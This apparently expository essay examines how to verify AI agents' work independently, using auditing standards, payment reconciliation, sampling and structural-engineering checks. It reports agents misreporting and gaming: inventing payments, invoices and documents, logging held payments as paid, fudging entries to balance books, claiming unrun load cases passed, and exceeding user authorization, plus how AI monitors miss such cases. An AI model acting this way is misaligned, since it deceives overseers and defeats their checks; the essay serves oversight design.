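Nuclear plants check important equipment using a strict method usually called independent verification. After one worker sets a valve, a second worker goes to it later, without the first, and determines its position from the valve itself. The separation in time and place keeps the second worker from just agreeing with the first. When two people go to the valve together, the checker has already heard what the answer should be, and both may be at the wrong valve.

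A reviewer who checks a payment inside the agent's chat window is much like a checker standing beside the worker. The reviewer has just read the agent's account and probably looks only at the documents the agent selected. To follow the nuclear example, the firm would send the reviewer only a payment reference, and the reviewer would look up the payment in the bank's records.

A check made after a payment or a chemical dose comes too late to stop it. Irreversible actions therefore need approval beforehand as well as a separate check afterward. For actions that are easy to undo, the check afterward may be enough.

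### A second AI model as the reviewer

AI reviewers don't get tired and cost little, so firms will be tempted to use them in place of people. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. AI review doesn't necessarily reduce the load on human reviewers, however. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, found no sign that those who used AI for review had less trouble keeping up. That may be because the most overloaded developers are the most likely to adopt it.

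AI reviewers can outperform hurried people. In Anthropic's test, an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%, and its performance did not decline over a session. A version of the reviewer did less well on real cases, missing 17% of the 52 Anthropic had earlier collected in which an agent exceeded what its user had authorized. Anthropic wrote that the reviewer does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

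In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat permission for one action as covering a similar one later. Permission that names the exact action would remove much of this guesswork.

False alarms may limit AI reviewers more than misses do. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 reports are false. An AI reviewer as accurate as the one Luo and colleagues tested, when given logs and code, would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 297 of the 990 true reports. A person would have to check 305 flags to find 8 misreports, and would probably soon start dismissing the flags.

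Designers can reduce missed cases by accepting more false alarms. The first stage of Anthropic's reviewer, a quick filter, missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases and wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% of ordinary actions but raised the share of real cases missed to 17%. For large payments, a firm might reasonably accept the higher rate of false alarms.

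The more often two reviewers miss the same misreports, the less the second one adds, and if they always miss the same ones, it adds nothing. If each misses 40% of misreports and their misses are independent, both will miss the same one 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But two AI models may well have learned from similar data, and they may read the same records. Suppose that 30 of every 100 misreports leave no trace in those records, so both reviewers miss all 30. Each also misses 10 of the other 70, and if those misses are independent, they have only one or two in common. Each reviewer still misses 40%, but both miss about 31%, nearly twice the 16% expected if all their misses were independent.

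Anthropic's results can be used to check whether human testers and an AI reviewer tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the AI reviewer let through, or about 5%, compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked, or about 15%. The commands that the AI reviewer missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their misses had been independent. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the AI reviewer alone to 89.6%. A firm that keeps a person as a backstop for an AI reviewer should measure how much that person adds, which it can do by planting errors that the AI reviewer is known to miss.

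Reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes if they look at different evidence. Anthropic's automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. The reviewer did worse when it was given both the explanations and the tool results. But Anthropic acknowledges that without the tool results, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Such a reviewer might stop an unauthorized payment but would not notice an invented invoice number.

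A second reviewer could cover that gap by comparing the agent's report with the bank's record and the supplier's invoice, without seeing the agent's log. Outside evidence matters because records that agree with one another can all be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* makes this point about automated checks that trace a result back to its source files, because these checks verify only that the files are consistent with one another. For many payments, the second reviewer could be ordinary matching software, which is cheaper than another AI model and less likely to miss the same errors as the agent.

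## Accounting: comparing the books with outside evidence

The results of matching software depend on the reliability of the records it compares, and auditors have detailed rules about which records to trust. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes these rules for audits of listed companies. Under its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors judge reliability largely by source. Outside evidence that they obtain directly ranks highest, as in the IAASB's rules. Original documents are also considered more reliable than converted copies, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion.

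When an agent keeps the books, some documents that auditors usually trust become weaker evidence. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for $4,180. The agent saves the attachment, copies the figures into the ledger and pays the bill. The table lists the evidence an auditor might have for this payment, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Could the agent have altered it? | What it can show |
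|---|---|---|
| The bank's record, which the auditor views on the bank's website | No | How much left the account, and where it went |
| The supplier's written reply to the auditor | Not unless the agent handles the exchange | What the supplier billed and received |
| A bank statement file that the agent downloaded | Yes | The same as the bank's record, if nobody changed the file |
| The invoice file that the agent saved | Yes | What the supplier billed, if this is the file the supplier sent |
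| The ledger entry | Yes, since the agent wrote it | What the agent recorded |
| The agent's explanation | Yes, since the agent wrote it | Where to look next |

An auditor could easily put too much trust in the bank statement the agent downloaded and the supplier invoice it saved. The bank and the supplier created these documents, but the agent handled them before the auditor saw them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, agents that could not find a document sometimes wrote one and saved it under the requested name.

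A document's appearance is also weaker evidence than it used to be. In *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech to the PCAOB's advisers in the fall of 2025, a board member described employees using image generators to produce fake receipts in seconds. The speech quotes an executive at SAP Concur, which sells expense software, who tells customers, "Do not trust your eyes." The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but they must do more work if something suggests a document is not genuine. As fakes improve, how a document reached the auditor becomes better evidence than how it looks.

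Asking the agent about its own actions adds little evidence, because its answer is another self-report. Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors cannot conclude that a control works from answers alone, even when those answers come from a company's staff.

### A month-end reconciliation

Suppose an agent pays a firm's suppliers throughout March, and the ledger takes its payment entries from the agent's log. The log lists 1,204 payments, but the bank's record, which the auditor obtained directly, shows 1,207 debits. Both lists add up to exactly $2,500,000, so a manager who compares only the totals will find nothing wrong.

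Software then searches for a debit with the same reference, amount and receiving account as each log entry. It finds 1,201 matches. Three logged payments have no debit, and six debits have no log entry. Each group totals $18,400.

| Appears only in | Amount | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Log | $9,600 | The bank is holding the payment for a second signature, but the agent logged it as paid |
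| Log | $6,300 | The payment gateway received no such request, so the agent invented the payment |
| Log | $2,500 | The agent sent the payment late on March 31, and the bank debited it on April 1 |
| Bank | $7,450 | The money went to an account that is not on the approved supplier list |
| Bank | $4,180 | The agent's first attempt timed out, and it paid the same invoice twice |
| Bank | $3,900 | The payment was proper, but the harness dropped the log entry |
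| Bank | $2,100 | A clerk had set up an automatic insurance payment |
| Bank | $735 | The bank charged overdraft interest |
| Bank | $35 | The bank charged a transfer fee |

Checking each payment in the log against the bank's record tests occurrence, and it reveals the invented payment and the one still awaiting a signature. It misses the duplicate and the $7,450 that went to an unapproved account. Checking each payment in the bank's record against the log tests completeness and reveals both, but it would not show that two suppliers are still waiting for their money.

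Comparing totals is almost useless here because the ledger and the bank both show $2,500,000 of payments. To correct the ledger, the firm removes $15,900 of payments that did not happen and adds $18,400 that it had not recorded. These corrections come to $34,300 but raise the ledger's total by only $2,500, to $2,502,500. The corrected total is $2,500 more than the bank's because one payment was still on its way at the end of the month.

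A checker should be more suspicious when two lists have identical totals but different numbers of items. Without the invented payment, the log's total would have been $6,300 less than the bank's, so the agent may have added the entry to close the gap. Some models in the AccountingBench test similarly used unrelated transactions to make balances agree.

The agent that made the payments should therefore not reconcile them, and an auditor shouldn't rely on a reconciliation the agent has done. The PCAOB lists a suitable procedure, reperformance, in which the auditor independently carries out a control that the company's staff originally performed. For a reconciliation, the auditor would match the books against the bank's own record again.

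Even the 1,201 matches show only that the money moved as recorded in the log. If the agent invented an invoice, entered it in the ledger and paid it, the payment would still match. The auditor also needs to know whether the firm ordered the goods, whether they arrived and whether the invoice came from the supplier. A person often has to judge the documents that establish this, and 14,000 sets a year are too many to read.

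### Sampling dollars instead of payments

Auditors often deal with this by making each payment's chance of selection proportional to its value. In this method, called monetary unit sampling, they select individual dollars and examine the payments that contain them. The GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), which US federal auditors use, includes examples of how to document it.

Suppose the firm recorded $30 million of payments over the year, and the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at $600,000. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines tolerable misstatement as the most an account could be wrong, in combination with other errors, without making the financial statements materially wrong. An auditor who wants 95% confidence and expects to find no errors divides the $600,000 by 3, which gives a sampling interval of $200,000. Dividing $30 million by this interval gives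 a sample of 150.

To draw the sample, the auditor lists the payments in order and keeps a running total. If the random starting point is the 73,000th dollar, the auditor examines the payments that contain that dollar, the 273,000th, the 473,000th and so on. A payment of $200,000 or more is certain to be in the sample. A $50,000 payment has a 25% chance, and the $4,180 payment has about a 2% chance.

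The 3 comes from the same arithmetic as random checks of reports, applied to dollars. If $600,000 of the $30 million is false, then 2% of the dollars are false. The chance that 150 randomly chosen dollars all miss them is 0.98 multiplied by itself 150 times, or about 4.8%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of selecting at least one. (The exact divisor is 2.996, the negative natural logarithm of 0.05.)

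If all 150 payments are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that the ledger does not overstate payments by more than $600,000. HighBond's audit software guide, *Monetary unit sampling*, gives a similar example, in which the estimated limit on misstatement is $28,702.70, just below the tolerable misstatement of $29,000.

One invented payment is enough to change the result. Suppose one of the 150 is a $40,000 payment that never happened. Because the auditor looked at only one dollar in each $200,000, this payment represents $200,000 of likely error in the account. Adding an allowance for the chance that the sample caught too few errors raises the 95% limit to about $949,000, above the tolerable $600,000. The auditor then has to do more work or ask the firm to correct the account.

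With a catch rate of 60%, the chance of missing the problem rises from about 5% to 16%. The PCAOB classes such oversights as nonsampling risk, which it says good planning and supervision can make negligible (in the wording in force until December 15, 2026). The tests of human reviewers suggest this is too optimistic, at least for people who check long runs of similar items.

Monetary unit sampling can't find payments that are missing from the ledger and is unlikely to find greatly understated ones, because a payment's chance of selection depends on its recorded amount. If the agent paid $90,000 but recorded $900, the chance of selection falls from 45% to 0.45%.

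The PCAOB tells auditors to look for omitted items in a source that includes them. For payments, that source is the bank's record. If the agent never entered a bill that was still unpaid at the end of March, the bank's record for March won't show it either. For these bills, the PCAOB suggests looking at payments made after the period ends. An April payment for goods that arrived in March would reveal the missing bill.

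The method is also poor at finding small payments that matter for reasons other than size. The $7,450 payment to an unapproved account would have less than a 4% chance of being selected, even in a sample drawn from the bank's record. It is far below the tolerable amount of $600,000, but the PCAOB requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of an error as well as its amount, and discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a wider look at the audit. Software should therefore match every payment to the bank's record before anyone draws a sample.

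When sampled payments have no invoice on file, the auditor can't replace them with ones that are easier to check. Under the PCAOB's rule, the auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if those payments were wrong. If it would, the auditor has to find other evidence, such as a delivery record, and should also consider why the invoices are missing.

### Outside documents that pass through the company

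An auditor often receives a bank statement or supplier's invoice from the company being audited rather than from the bank or supplier. In June 2024 the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105 to cover such documents when they are electronic. The paragraph applies to fiscal years that began on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies it first applies to the 2026 audit.

The paragraph requires the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including any changes made along the way. The auditor must also test either whether the company modified the information or the controls that should have prevented this.

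If the agent downloaded a bank statement, the auditor would trace the file from the bank's website to the folder where the agent saved it. The auditor could then download a fresh copy from the bank and compare the two line by line, or test whether the folder's permissions prevent the agent from changing a saved file.

Auditors worried about the cost of the second part. The CAQ (2023), a group that represents US audit firms, objected that the proposed version appeared to require tests of computer controls in every case. The final text lets the auditor test the information itself instead. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), the PCAOB will not object if the auditor performs no separate tests, provided the auditor concludes that there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone changed the information enough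 to make it unreliable.

That relief makes sense for a file that nobody in the company can edit. In a PCAOB staff example, suppliers send PDF invoices, which the company uploads to its own storage and keeps exactly as received. If an agent uploads the invoices and can also edit or replace them, an auditor would have trouble concluding that there is only a remote possibility they were changed. The company could fix this cheaply by having its mail server save a copy of each incoming invoice in storage that the agent can read but not write to.

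### Confirmations and who controls the channel

An auditor can bypass the company's files by requesting a confirmation, which is a written reply sent directly by an outside party. For example, a bank might confirm an account balance, or a customer might confirm a debt. The PCAOB's current standard on confirmations, *AS 2310*, took effect for fiscal years ending on or after June 15, 2025. Under this standard, the auditor must verify cash held by a third party either through confirmations or by looking directly at the third party's records.

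A confirmation is independent evidence only if the company being audited doesn't control the channel it travels through. Suppose a company has $200,000 in the bank but claims to have $5 million. It gives the auditor a post office box it controls as the bank's address. The auditor writes to the box, and somebody at the company fills in $5 million, signs as a bank officer and posts the form back. The auditor now has a forgery that looks like the best kind of evidence.

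AS 2310 is meant to prevent this by requiring the auditor to choose the items, check that each request has the right address, send it directly and receive the reply directly. A reply that comes from a different address or has no signature may mean that someone intercepted it. If a reply goes to anyone else, the auditor has to ask for it again. The auditor also can't use an electronic confirmation service if the company can override the service's controls. The PCAOB reported in a 2023 Federal Register notice that it had taken enforcement action over failures to follow the earlier standard, including failures to keep control of the confirmation process.

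An agent that runs the finance department's mailbox could break this control without any plan to deceive. It might give the auditor an outdated address for the bank. It might also receive the bank's reply in the company's mailbox and copy the balance into a message to the auditor. The figure might be right, but the auditor would have the company's own report instead of the bank's confirmation. The company should keep its agents out of the exchange, and the auditor should get the bank's address from a source outside the company's files.

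The outside party may use an AI agent too. If the auditor asks a customer, "Do you owe this company $48,000?", the customer's agent might reply yes without looking up the balance. AS 2310 describes a safer request, called a blank form, which leaves the amount for the customer to fill in. The PCAOB warns that fewer people reply to blank forms because they take more effort. Response rates may improve as software answers more of the requests, but the auditor would still need to know whether the amount came from the customer's records.

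For cash, the auditor can also view the account on the bank's secure website. This is probably the simplest way to check an agent's payments, since the website lists the debits needed for the reconciliation. The auditor has to view the account personally, because a screenshot from the company's agent would be another file supplied by the company.

### Relying on last year's test of a control

Auditors of many listed US companies also give an opinion on the controls behind the accounts, such as a check that stops the company from paying an invoice twice. A year with no duplicate payments does not prove that the check worked, because there may have been no duplicate invoices to catch. The PCAOB's standard for these audits, *AS 2201*, therefore requires the auditor to test a control directly rather than infer from the absence of errors that it works.

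Auditors do not always have to retest a fully automated control every year. An ordinary program that blocks a payment when the supplier, invoice number and amount match those of an earlier payment treats the same case the same way every time. If the auditor tested the program last year, confirms that it has not changed since, and finds that the general controls over the company's software still work, the auditor can rely on the old test. The PCAOB, which calls this benchmarking, sets no fixed interval for retesting, but Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, describes three years as usual.

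AS 2201 does not mention AI, but its reasons for allowing the shortcut apply poorly to an agent. Suppose the firm replaces the program with an agent to look for duplicate invoices. The agent may notice that "Inv. 2291" and "2291-A" are the same bill, which the program would have missed. It may also flag one pair on Monday and overlook a similar pair on Tuesday. If it misses 5% of duplicates, it will pass a single test 95% of the time and 25 tests in a row 28% of the time.

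The auditor therefore has to treat the agent more like an employee and test a sample. AS 2315 gives 5% as an example of the highest failure rate that might be acceptable for a control on which the auditor relies heavily. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5%, the auditor needs 59 tests with no failures.

Those tests apply only to the version the auditor tested. AS 2201 favors benchmarking for stable programs with reliable records of when anyone last changed them, and it mentions purchased software that the customer cannot alter as a good candidate. The customer cannot alter a hosted AI model either, but the supplier can. If the supplier changes the model three times in a year, the auditor might need four sets of 59 tests, or 236 tests, for a control that once needed one test every few years.

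The firm can change the agent's behavior too. The PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on files, tables and settings, such as a table of interest rates. For an agent, these would include its instructions, its tools and the supplier list it reads. Freezing the model's version would remove one source of change, but the agent could still treat similar cases differently.

If an outside supplier runs the agent as part of the firm's accounting system, the firm's auditor may be able to use a report by the supplier's auditor. The report has to include tests of whether the controls worked, because a description of the controls is not evidence that they did. A report on January to September does not cover a model the supplier introduced in November, so the firm's auditor has to ask what changed and may need to do further tests.

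A firm can avoid much of this work by using ordinary software for the control itself. The agent could suggest possible duplicates, while a fixed program blocks any payment that repeats an earlier supplier, invoice number and amount. The auditor could then benchmark the program as before and treat the agent's suggestions as a supplement to the control.

### Are the existing standards enough?

No PCAOB standard is specifically about AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) says that the amendments containing paragraph .10A cover the analysis of electronic information and leave out matters specific to AI. According to CalCPA, a California accountants' society, the board sought comments in early 2026 on its 2026 to 2030 plans, including how to update its standards for AI. The board's chief auditor's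 office is setting up a process for answering new questions about AI in audits.

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), whose standards cover audits of private US companies, also relies on its existing rules and adds guidance on applying them. COSO, a committee whose framework companies use to assess their internal controls, has published material on generative AI. According to Ghani, an accounting manager writing in ACCA's magazine, COSO thinks the technology needs additional controls for transparency, validation and ethical safeguards.

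There is a good argument that auditors need no new standard. The existing ones rank evidence by its source, which works whether an employee, an ordinary program or an agent wrote the ledger. An auditor who uses information the company produced must already test that it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that make it so. Under that rule, an auditor who uses an agent's log would check it through the bank reconciliation. Detailed rules about AI might also be out of date within a year. CalCPA reports that audit firms largely believe the existing standards don't hinder the use of AI.

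But the PCAOB has not confirmed that belief, so a firm that relies on it could learn during an inspection that the board disagrees. Large audit firms asked for clear guidance in their responses to the board's request. They need it on benchmarking, for example, because one auditor can reason from AS 2201 that an agent is a poor candidate, while another could read the same words and treat a hosted model as purchased software that the customer cannot change.

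Another gap, which better guidance for auditors would not fill, is in what companies must record. US companies must keep records that accurately reflect their transactions, but a transaction here means the payment, not the steps the agent took before making it. A company could probably meet this duty without recording whether the agent opened the approved supplier list before paying.

The existing standards therefore seem adequate for deciding whether money moved as the books record, but they are less adequate for deciding whether an agent did its required checks. The most useful addition would probably be short guidance stating that an agent's own log does not show that a control operated, and that a new model version requires a new test.

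### When the auditor uses an agent

Auditors have begun to use AI in their own work, though mostly for tasks such as drafting memos and researching accounting policies. If an audit firm gives an agent the sample of 150 payments to check, the agent's statement that every invoice supports its payment is also a self-report. The agent may have opened 140 invoices and assumed the rest were fine. Its working paper, the document that records what an auditor did and found, would look the same as if it had opened all 150.

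PCAOB inspectors have already found related problems. CalCPA describes audit firms that used AI to pick out unusual ledger entries but did not document how they had set up the tool, what data it used or how they dealt with false alarms. The missing documentation is a deficiency even if the tool's results were right. For audits of private companies, the AICPA requires working papers that let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job understand what the AI did and why the team accepted its results, so a note that "AI tool was used" is not enough.

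Ordinary review may not catch information that an agent has invented. Ghani lists several reports from the largest accounting firms that contained invented references or inaccurate case studies. Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the government for one, and EY's Canadian firm withdrew another in May 2026 after an investigation found that as many as 60% of its references might be invented. These were consulting and research reports, not audits, which have stricter documentation rules, but someone presumably reviewed them before publication. The EY report also contradicted itself, which a reviewer could have noticed without checking any outside source. Its summary valued the whole market for loyalty points at just over $200 billion and said at most half of the points were unused, but later pages valued the unused points alone at more than $200 billion.

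A PCAOB board member has warned that inspectors could demand so much documentation of AI models that using them would cost more than sampling by hand. For the 150 payments, however, a list from the document store of the invoices the agent opened would take little work to produce and would reveal the ten it skipped. A person could then reread a random selection of the other 140 to test the agent's conclusions.

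## Engineering: checking a design independently of its designer

The strength of an unbuilt beam can't be checked against an outside record, as a bill payment can be checked against a bank's. Before construction, most of the evidence is calculations, and an agent may have produced all of them. Engineers have two long-standing protections against a wrong calculation. Under licensing law, one person is answerable for the design and is expected to control the work while it is under way. For important structures, a second engineer also works out the answer without using the first engineer's calculations.

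### Responsible charge

American engineers may seal a design only if they were in responsible charge of it. The model law of NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards, defines responsible charge as "the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". According to NSPE, the National Society of Professional Engineers, the engineer must be active in the work from conception to completion. An engineer who had no part in the design and only reviewed the drawings after somebody else prepared them does not meet the definition.

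The rule exists because a finished drawing shows little of the reasoning behind it. It gives the size of a beam, but usually not which loads the designer left out, which alternatives they rejected, or how they expected the ends of the beam to behave. An engineer who first sees the work at that stage can check that it looks sensible, but would have to redo much of the design to know whether it is right.

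NSPE still lets engineers delegate engineering decisions to people they direct and control, and senior engineers routinely seal calculations that junior staff prepared. An agent is harder to direct and control because it can make hundreds of small decisions in a few minutes, such as which loads act together or which warnings to ignore. An engineer who sees nothing until the agent has finished is only reviewing documents after they were prepared, however carefully.

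To stay in charge, the engineer would probably have to set the loads, the supports and the design code before the agent starts. The agent would then stop at agreed points so that the engineer could inspect the model itself, because the agent's progress summaries may be false. Working this way would lose some of the time the agent saves, but less than it might seem, because much of the labor in a design is arithmetic and drafting that involves few decisions.

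### A sealed design with missing safety features

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion announced in its September newsletter (NSPE, 2025), applies the rule to "Engineer A", an environmental engineer whose mentor had reviewed Engineer A's drafts until retiring. Without that help, Engineer A used AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changing groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but only skimmed the plans. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features that local regulations required.

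NSPE's ethics board found that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the AI drafting tool and its output before sealing the plans. The board did not object to the tool itself. It compared directing an AI tool with directing an intern, and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, then challenge and understand the result before accepting it.

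The board was easier on the report than on the plans. It accepted that thorough checking had kept the text under Engineer A's direction and control, but faulted the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for missing citations. This is a little hard to reconcile with NSPE's position on reviewing documents after preparation, because the AI had written the first draft. The board was probably more lenient because Engineer A had monitored the site for more than a year and supplied the material, so the AI was mostly writing up engineering that a person had done, whereas it had done much of the engineering for the plans. A firm could likewise supervise an agent most closely where the agent does the engineering rather than writing up a person's work.

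The client could read the plans and so found Engineer A's errors. A school board buying a gymnasium roof usually can't read the plans, and a wrong number in a calculation is harder to see than a missing safety feature.

### What licensing bodies ask for

NCEES adopted its Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. The statement's text accompanies a letter to engineers in Idaho, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, 2026). The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025) gives more detailed guidance in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, as does PEGNL (2026), the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work*. The table compares the position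 statement and both guidelines with the NSPE opinion.

| Guidance | Checking the AI's work | Records | Telling the client | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES Position Statement 6.10 | Independent checks before anyone uses the output | Methods, data sources and assumptions | No duty stated | None unless a state adopts it |
| North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors | The engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | All data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the tool and validation procedures | No duty stated | Guidelines that interpret binding rules |
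| PEGNL | Independent verification by traditional methods or professional judgment | The tool and its version, its role, the sources and the validation steps | Required where AI materially influences the work | Not following it could lead to discipline |
| NSPE | At least as much scrutiny as human work | Citations of technical sources | Not required unless the contract requires it, but encouraged where AI plays a significant role | An ethics opinion from a professional society |

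North Carolina has the most demanding rule on checking, but it only requires engineers to be able to reproduce the AI's output. An engineer who could easily recalculate a beam by hand meets that requirement without ever doing so. The rule still helps keep engineers within their competence, because someone who couldn't do the work without AI isn't qualified to judge the AI's answer. For a model with thousands of members, reproducing the output would presumably mean using ordinary structural software.

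PEGNL requires engineers to verify each output, but it lets them do this through "professional judgment", which could mean little more than deciding that a number looks about right. Its rules for testing a tool before use are firmer. Engineers have to try the tool on problems with known answers, see how changing the inputs affects the results, and record the tests. PEGNL also recognizes that nobody can inspect the internal logic of most tools built on language models, so it expects closer human review of their output.

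NSPE's opinion is inconsistent about disclosure. It says the AI's contribution was large enough to warrant disclosure under the rule on giving credit for engineering work, but concludes that there was no duty to tell the client. Disclosure probably matters more to the person checking the design than to the client, because a checker who knows that an agent built the model can look for the mistakes agents tend to make. PEGNL includes reviewers among the people who need to know what part AI played.

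None of the four documents specifies whether the records may come from the AI tool. An engineer could therefore appear to comply by filling a project file with an agent's own account of how it validated its work.

The differences in legal force matter less than they might because responsible charge is already binding. North Carolina's administrative code, for example, bars engineers from sealing work they were not in responsible charge of, whether or not they used AI. The Idaho board told engineers that the state has not adopted the NCEES statement into law or rule. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised in 2024 that its laws and rules do not directly ban AI software. NSPE warns on its *Board of Ethical Review Cases* page that its ethics opinions are not legal advice.

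How boards will apply the old rule to agents is less certain. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, suggests a test for complaints. Investigators would ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. She expects guidance to be inconsistent until state and national rules settle. Her article is a personal view, not NCEES policy.

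### A beam with the wrong supports

A beam design shows why carefully reviewing an agent's calculations may not be enough. Suppose an agent has to design a beam 10 meters long that carries 20 kilonewtons (kN), or roughly two metric tons, per meter. The beam is simply supported, meaning that it rests on a support at each end and its ends can rotate freely as it bends.

The strength the beam needs depends mainly on the largest bending moment, which is a force multiplied by a distance. For a simply supported beam of length L carrying a load of w per meter, the largest moment is in the middle and equals wL²/8. Here that is 20 × 10² ÷ 8, or 250 kNm.

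The agent builds a computer model of the beam but fixes its ends, as if they were set in massive walls. The largest moment in a beam with fixed ends is wL²/12, so the software reports 167 kNm.

| | Real beam, ends free to rotate | Agent's model, ends fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Total upward force from the supports | 200 kN | 200 kN |
| Moment at each end | 0 | 167 kNm |
| Moment in the middle | 250 kNm | 83 kNm |
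| Largest moment | 250 kNm | 167 kNm |

A common first check on a model is that the supports push up as hard as the loads push down. The load is 20 kN/m × 10 m, or 200 kN, and each support in the model pushes up with 100 kN, so the model passes. The real supports would also push up with 100 kN each, so this check doesn't distinguish the two beams. A more thorough check doesn't either. For a beam with this load and the same support at both ends, the sizes of the end moment and the middle moment must add up to 250 kNm. They do in the model, because the software solved it correctly even though it describes the wrong beam.

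Rerunning the agent's model would also give 167 kNm. So would checking its arithmetic line by line, because the arithmetic is right.

A hand calculation takes about a minute. The checker imagines cutting the beam in the middle and considers the left half. The support pushes up with 100 kN, 5 meters from the cut, which gives 500 kNm. The load on that half is 100 kN, centered 2.5 meters from the cut, which gives 250 kNm in the opposite direction and leaves 250 kNm. The checker has to learn how the ends behave from the drawing of the connections, because a checker who relies on the agent's description of the model may also treat the ends as fixed.

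The error could be dangerous. A steel beam just strong enough for 167 kNm would have to resist 50% more, which could use up most or all of its safety margin. A reinforced concrete beam could be worse off, because designers put the steel bars where the model shows they are needed. The agent would put most of the bars near the top of the beam at its ends, where the real moment is zero, and only enough in the middle to resist 83 kNm, a third of the real moment there.

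If built, the beam would sag about five times as far under the load as the model predicted. A surveyor could measure the sag only after the beam was built and loaded, when people might already be standing underneath it.

### Evidence for "all load cases run"

A structure has to resist many combinations of loads, called load cases, such as a crowded floor in calm weather or a strong wind on an empty building. Suppose the engineer's design brief for a small hall lists 24 load cases, and the agent reports, "All load cases run, and all members pass." Records can settle this claim because it is about the agent's actions. The best records come from the solver, the ordinary software that does the structural calculation.

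| File | Who or what writes it | What it shows in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Design brief | The engineer | 24 load cases |
| Solver input | The agent | 24 load cases, but one called "wind from west" has no load attached |
| Solver results | The solver | Results for 22 cases, and error messages for the other two |
| Solver run log | The solver | The last run finished at 10:05 |
| Model history | The document store | At 11:30 the agent lengthened the main beam from 9 meters to 10 |

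The claim is false because two cases never produced results. A checker would find this by matching the brief against the results case by case. The results are also for an earlier design with a 9-meter beam. Under the same load, the largest moment in a simply supported 9-meter beam is 202.5 kNm, so the results understate the moment in the 10-meter beam by 19%. A checker who looked only for 24 names in the input file would have missed both errors.

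Comparing the loads with the forces at the supports exposes the empty wind case, although it did not expose the wrongly fixed ends. If the brief calls for a sideways load of 60 kN and the sideways forces at the supports add up to zero, the model is missing the load. The checker has to take the 60 kN from the brief, because the wind load in the agent's model is zero and the forces there balance.

These files are good evidence only if the solver saves its results where the agent can't change or replace them. If the firm can't protect the results, the checker can run the input file again. This takes little effort because an ordinary solver normally gives the same answer to the same input. The rerun would show that the solver can handle all the cases, but it would still model the beam's ends as fixed.

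### Who checks, and how separately

The UK grades its checks on highway structures because a second design team is worth the cost for a major bridge but not for a simple beam. Standards for Highways' *CG 300* (2025) sets out the approval procedure for structures on motorways and trunk roads, and most highway authorities use it, according to Bridge Forum's *DMRB CG 300 Technical approval of highway structures*. The designer proposes one of four categories based on the consequences of failure, the complexity of the design and the cost over its lifetime, and a technical approval authority must agree. These details come from the February 2025 version, which a later one has replaced.

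| Category | Who checks the design |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Another engineer, who may belong to the design team |
| 2 | A separate team, which may belong to the same organization |
| 3 | A team from a separate organization, which the designer proposes and the authority must accept |

Designing Buildings Wiki's *Design and Check Certificates* gives roadside masts as an example of category 0. It also explains that the designer and checker sign one combined certificate for categories 0 and 1 but separate certificates for categories 2 and 3.

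The highest category calls for a separate organization because colleagues tend to make the same mistakes. They use the same spreadsheets and templates, may have learned shortcuts from the same senior engineer, and answer to a manager who wants the job finished. An outside firm's habits may be no better, but they are less likely to produce the same error.

The checker also has to do fresh calculations. Standards for Highways requires the checker's models and analysis to be independent of the designer's and bars the two sides from exchanging calculation sheets, in a clause that is not limited to category 3. Someone who reads the agent's calculation for the beam will see "ends fixed", the right formula for fixed ends and a correctly calculated result of 167 kNm. Someone who starts from the drawings will probably get 250 kNm. Either number looks plausible alone, but the difference between them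 means that at least one side has made a mistake.

The designer and checker may consult each other to see whether their results are comparable, but they don't have to use the same method, and using different ones can be an advantage. For instance, software analyzes a thick concrete wall by dividing it into small pieces. If the pieces are too large or badly shaped, the software may understate the shear, the force that tends to slide one part of the wall past the next. A checker who divides the wall in the same way could repeat the error, while a rough hand calculation might reveal it. If the designer and checker can't resolve a disagreement, they have to tell the approval authority immediately.

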